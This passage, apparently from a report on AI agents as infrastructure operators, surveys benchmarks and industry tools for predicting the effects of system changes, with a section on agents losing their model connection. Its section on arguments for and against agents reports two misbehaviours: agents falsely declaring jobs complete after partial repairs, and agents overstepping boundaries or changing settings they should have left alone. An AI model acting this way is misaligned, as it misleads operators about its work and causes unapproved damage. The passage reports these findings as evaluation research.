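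Both agents saw the bad tag only after it had reached the running system. An agent that saw the change earlier could have checked whether the tag pointed to a working version, but SRE-Marathon does not test this. Its catalogue of faults would be a good basis for such a test, because some of the faults are introduced by plausible code changes that pass the service's basic checks. Before release, researchers could show an agent these changes along with some harmless ones, and score its predictions of what, if anything, each would break.

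### Tests of prediction before a change

*Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of hidden dependencies. The researchers propose a change to one component of a connected software system. The change passes every test in its own component, like the delivery team's file in the invented shop. A language model predicts which other components will break, and the researchers then run the system to see which ones do.

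The model is compared with a program that follows a map of known dependencies and marks everything connected to the change. This program can't determine whether a connected component will tolerate the change, and it misses any dependency that is not on the map.

The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the prediction includes most of the broken components and few others. For example, if a change breaks four components and the model names five, three of them correctly, it has found 75% of the broken components and 60% of its predictions are right. Its F1 is then 0.67.

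On artificial systems, the dependency map scored 0.43 and a model trained on the results of earlier changes scored 0.57. For failures that spread through links missing from the map, the scores were 0.19 and 0.30. In real software libraries, they were only 0.14 and 0.20. The trained model did better than the map but still did badly on the missing links, which matter most here.

Su and colleagues also tested whether the predictions led to better decisions. The agent could update other components in advance so that the change would not break them. Each run started with 1 point and lost 0.25 for every broken component, 0.05 for every advance update and 0.05 for releasing the change.

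| Decision | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Update none | 0.50 for breakage, 0.05 for release | 0.45 |
| Update all six | 0.30 for updates, 0.05 for release | 0.65 |
| Update the two that would break | 0.10 for updates, 0.05 for release | 0.85 |

Under this scoring, updating a component is worthwhile if it has more than a 20% chance of breaking, so even an uncertain prediction is useful. Training raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.77 on artificial systems and from 0.45 to 0.61 on real libraries. After training, the agent listed about half of the affected components in the real libraries, up from 28%.

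The models in this experiment were far smaller than those in Incident-Arena, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do. The experiment also covered code changes, not settings on live servers. In some comparisons, checking every component worked better than relying on the predictions, provided the checks required few resources.

*MongoBench* (2026) tests a narrower prediction, which records a database query will match. All four models tested misjudged queries that combined rules with surprising effects. The empty value in Cloudflare's clean-up job had a similarly surprising effect. Giving the models a written list of the rules helped unevenly. Running the query on the database was more reliable, but a model sometimes rewrote the query first and got the result of a different one. *MongoBench* recommends running the real system and using its answer unchanged wherever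 this takes few resources.

Language models may also misjudge the size of an effect. Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, asked models to forecast what would happen if a customer call centre changed its staffing or introduced an AI voice agent. Models from every developer got the direction of each effect right but exaggerated its size. They overestimated the repeat calls caused by the voice agent about fivefold. If models also exaggerated the effects of infrastructure changes, an agent would be too cautious, whereas the operators in these outages expected too little harm. The result may not transfer, because a call centre is very different from a computer network.

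Other tests come closer to the right setting, but they check what a model or agent did, not whether it foresaw the effects. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) covers infrastructure code, the files from which tools build servers, networks and permissions. A model receives all of a project's files and a written request, and automatic tests check that its edits create the right parts with the right permissions. An edit could pass and still break a service outside the project that relied on the old arrangement. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 combinations of agents and models on 12 infrastructure tasks. According to Fu and colleagues, the suite repeats its checks under load and after a restart, and flags risky commands.

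None of these tests measures how well an agent predicts the effect of a new setting on a live system, so nobody can yet quantify the ability that would have prevented these outages.

### How companies screen risky changes

Some companies already use machine learning, including language models, to estimate how risky a change is before release. *SENTRY* (2026) explains that banks and other financial firms want this because they process hundreds of thousands of change requests a year. The person requesting a change usually rates its risk in a questionnaire, and many major incidents came from changes rated as low risk. About four people review each request, in 10 minutes on average, and may have to consult several systems to learn what depends on the part being changed. SENTRY instead combines 27 measured features of a change with a search for similarities between the request's text and past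 problems.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar system at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. A language model helps turn each code change into features, and a trained classifier uses those features to predict the change's risk. The researchers linked changes to the post-mortems that listed them as a cause and found that about 5% of changes led to an incident.

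When 5% of changes are harmful, a classifier that approves every change is right 95% of the time but catches none of the harmful ones. Suppose a better classifier catches 80% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it would flag 40 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 harmless ones. About 70% of its warnings would be false, and reviewers may start to ignore them.

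*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) applies language models to the same problem at a company it calls "FAANGCompany", where engineers submit tens of thousands of code changes a day. The company used to ban all changes during busy periods such as the holiday season. It now manages the risk of each change individually, so accurate risk estimates matter more.

These systems learn from past incidents, so they are best at recognising changes that resemble earlier failures. *Learning from Change* (2026), a study at a regulated organisation, found that a successful release history lowered a change's predicted risk. This is sensible on average, but CrowdStrike's detection rules and Microsoft's gateway code both had successful histories. The study also suggests handling low-risk changes automatically and sending the riskiest to experts. This would save reviewers' time,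 but it would let through routine changes that nobody considered dangerous, the kind that caused most of these outages.

A more ambitious approach predicts what a change will do, rather than only how risky it is. *Neural Change Prediction* (2026) trains a separate model for each program on pairs of code changes and their effects. The models' predictions depend heavily on their training examples. A latent fault has had no effect yet, so such a model would have few examples to learn from.

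### Arguments for and against agents as operators

The main argument for agents is that they can read much more than one engineer and don't get bored. An agent could compare CrowdStrike's definition file with the sensor's code before every release, or search all of Cloudflare's queries for those that a permission change would affect. A reviewer with ten minutes couldn't do either. AWS's AI assistant made this kind of comparison after the DynamoDB outage and found the race condition.

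Agents see only what their tools return. One SREGym problem simulated a disk that sometimes failed to read data. Claude Code and an agent called Stratus each tried it three times and always blamed the application's error handling. Neither suggested examining the disk. A person might make the same mistake, but would be more likely to ask a colleague who works on hardware.

Agents may also take a reassuring signal as proof that nothing is wrong. In 595 Incident-Arena runs on tasks with several faults, the agent made only part of the necessary repair, and in 549 of those runs it declared the job complete. Fu and colleagues observe that agents tend to stop once the alarm is quiet. This suggests that an agent might also accept approval from a faulty validator like CrowdStrike's, though Incident-Arena did not test this directly.

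In Incident-Arena, agents made their first correct move after a median of 3.3 minutes. That speed helps in an outage, but in a routine change it leaves less time for a slow problem to appear or for a person to object. Agents can also exceed their instructions. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents given vague instructions for operations work overstepped a boundary in 56% to 68% of runs.

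If an operator has one agent propose a change and a copy of the same model review it, both are likely to overlook the same thing. Even a model from another company may not be an independent reviewer, because all four models failed in *MongoBench*, and Siddiqui and Perera found the same exaggeration in models from every developer. The ten models in Incident-Arena failed in different ways, which gives some reason for hope. The GPT-6 models often ran out of time, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7 more often changed settings they should have left alone.

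Few experiments compare agents with people. In DBA-Bench, a database repair test described by Fu and colleagues, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system 17.9%. Nobody has published a similar comparison for predicting the effects of a configuration change. SENTRY's questionnaires suggest that people may not be very good at this either, and the operators who missed the dependencies in these outages had plenty of experience.

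Operators can limit the damage even without knowing whether agents can foresee it. SRE-Marathon's software blocked actions outside the agent's permitted area, just as a minimum-capacity limit would have blocked the S3 command. A survey, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), argues that an agent's authority should grow only when tests at the same level of authority show that systems recover and side effects are acceptable. By that standard, the published results support letting agents investigate, run tests and propose changes, but not yet letting them make network-wide changes alone.

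### Where more reading would help

Reading helps an agent most with faults that are visible in the text, as in seven of the eleven outages, provided the agent has access to both sides of the mismatch. In an experiment by Su and colleagues, showing the model how each component used the altered part raised its score on unmapped links from 0.14 to 0.20. Adding records of how the components interacted while running lowered the score until the researchers doubled the amount of text the model could take in. An agent with access to all of a company's code still has to pick out the relevant part.

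An agent can read code and suggest tests for faults that appear only under real conditions, but reading is no substitute for running those tests. An agent might have noticed the lock in Microsoft's gateway code, but someone would still have had to measure the load at which the gateways failed.

Weaknesses that only a total failure exposes are the hardest to foresee, because there is often no record of them. One SREGym problem shows how difficult such failures are to understand even afterwards. It sets a hotel-booking application to give up on an internal request after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, then sends it 3,000 requests a second and briefly overloads its processors. If every attempt times out, each request becomes 31 attempts, and 3,000 requests a second become 93,000. The application then stays overloaded after the disturbance ends, as EC2's lease manager did in October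 2025.

The agents usually found the bad retry settings, but in problems of this type, none of them identified both the settings and the shortage of computing capacity that interacted with them. These agents could query a system that had already failed. An agent trying to foresee the collapse would have had only two settings that each looked like an ordinary choice.

### An agent can lose its own model

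Unlike human operators, most agents depend on an internet connection to a language model. The program that runs the commands may be on the operator's own machine, but the model that chooses them usually runs in another company's data centre. After each command, the program sends the result to the model and waits for the next instruction. If a change breaks that connection, the agent stops partway through and can neither finish the change nor undo it.

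An engineer who loses the network can still think, telephone a colleague or drive to the data centre, as Facebook's engineers did, but an agent that loses access to its model can do only what somebody programmed in advance. If the operator also relies on agents for repairs, it loses them during the outage it needs them to fix.

During Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT and its video app Sora had trouble, and Claude reportedly did too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). User complaints listed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also included Character AI, a chatbot service. These reports are only indirect evidence that agents would have stopped, because agents usually reach a model through a programming interface, which may keep working when the chat website fails.

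The Microsoft outage of November 2026 affected AI products mainly by cutting them off from their data. Microsoft's Copilot assistant had trouble loading its chat and answering, and could not reliably reach users' emails, calendars and files, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic reported problems with their connectors, the links that let ChatGPT and Claude use a customer's Microsoft 365 account. ITPro quoted OpenAI's warning that new connections "may be broken". An agent that loses a connector can still reason and report the problem, but it might mistake missing data for an empty mailbox or calendar.

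The most direct circular dependency is an agent managing the network or cloud that its own model depends on. An agent running on Cloudflare's service for AI models would have stopped in June 2025, when every request to that service failed. An agent changing the database permission in November 2025 might have lost access to its model about 15 minutes later, if its requests passed through Cloudflare's proxy.

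A second company's model is not an independent backup if both companies rely on the same network. ChatGPT and Claude both appeared in the reports of trouble on 18 November 2025. A smaller model on the operator's own machines would avoid the shared dependency, but it would probably be less capable and would still need a working route to the systems it manages.

Google recommends a simpler protection, which is to roll back a change automatically if nobody confirms it in time. The rollback needs no model or network if it runs on the machine that receives the change. It would not catch every fault, because an agent might confirm a change that fails an hour later. Operators can test the rollback by cutting an agent off from its model halfway through a harmless change and checking whether the old settings return.
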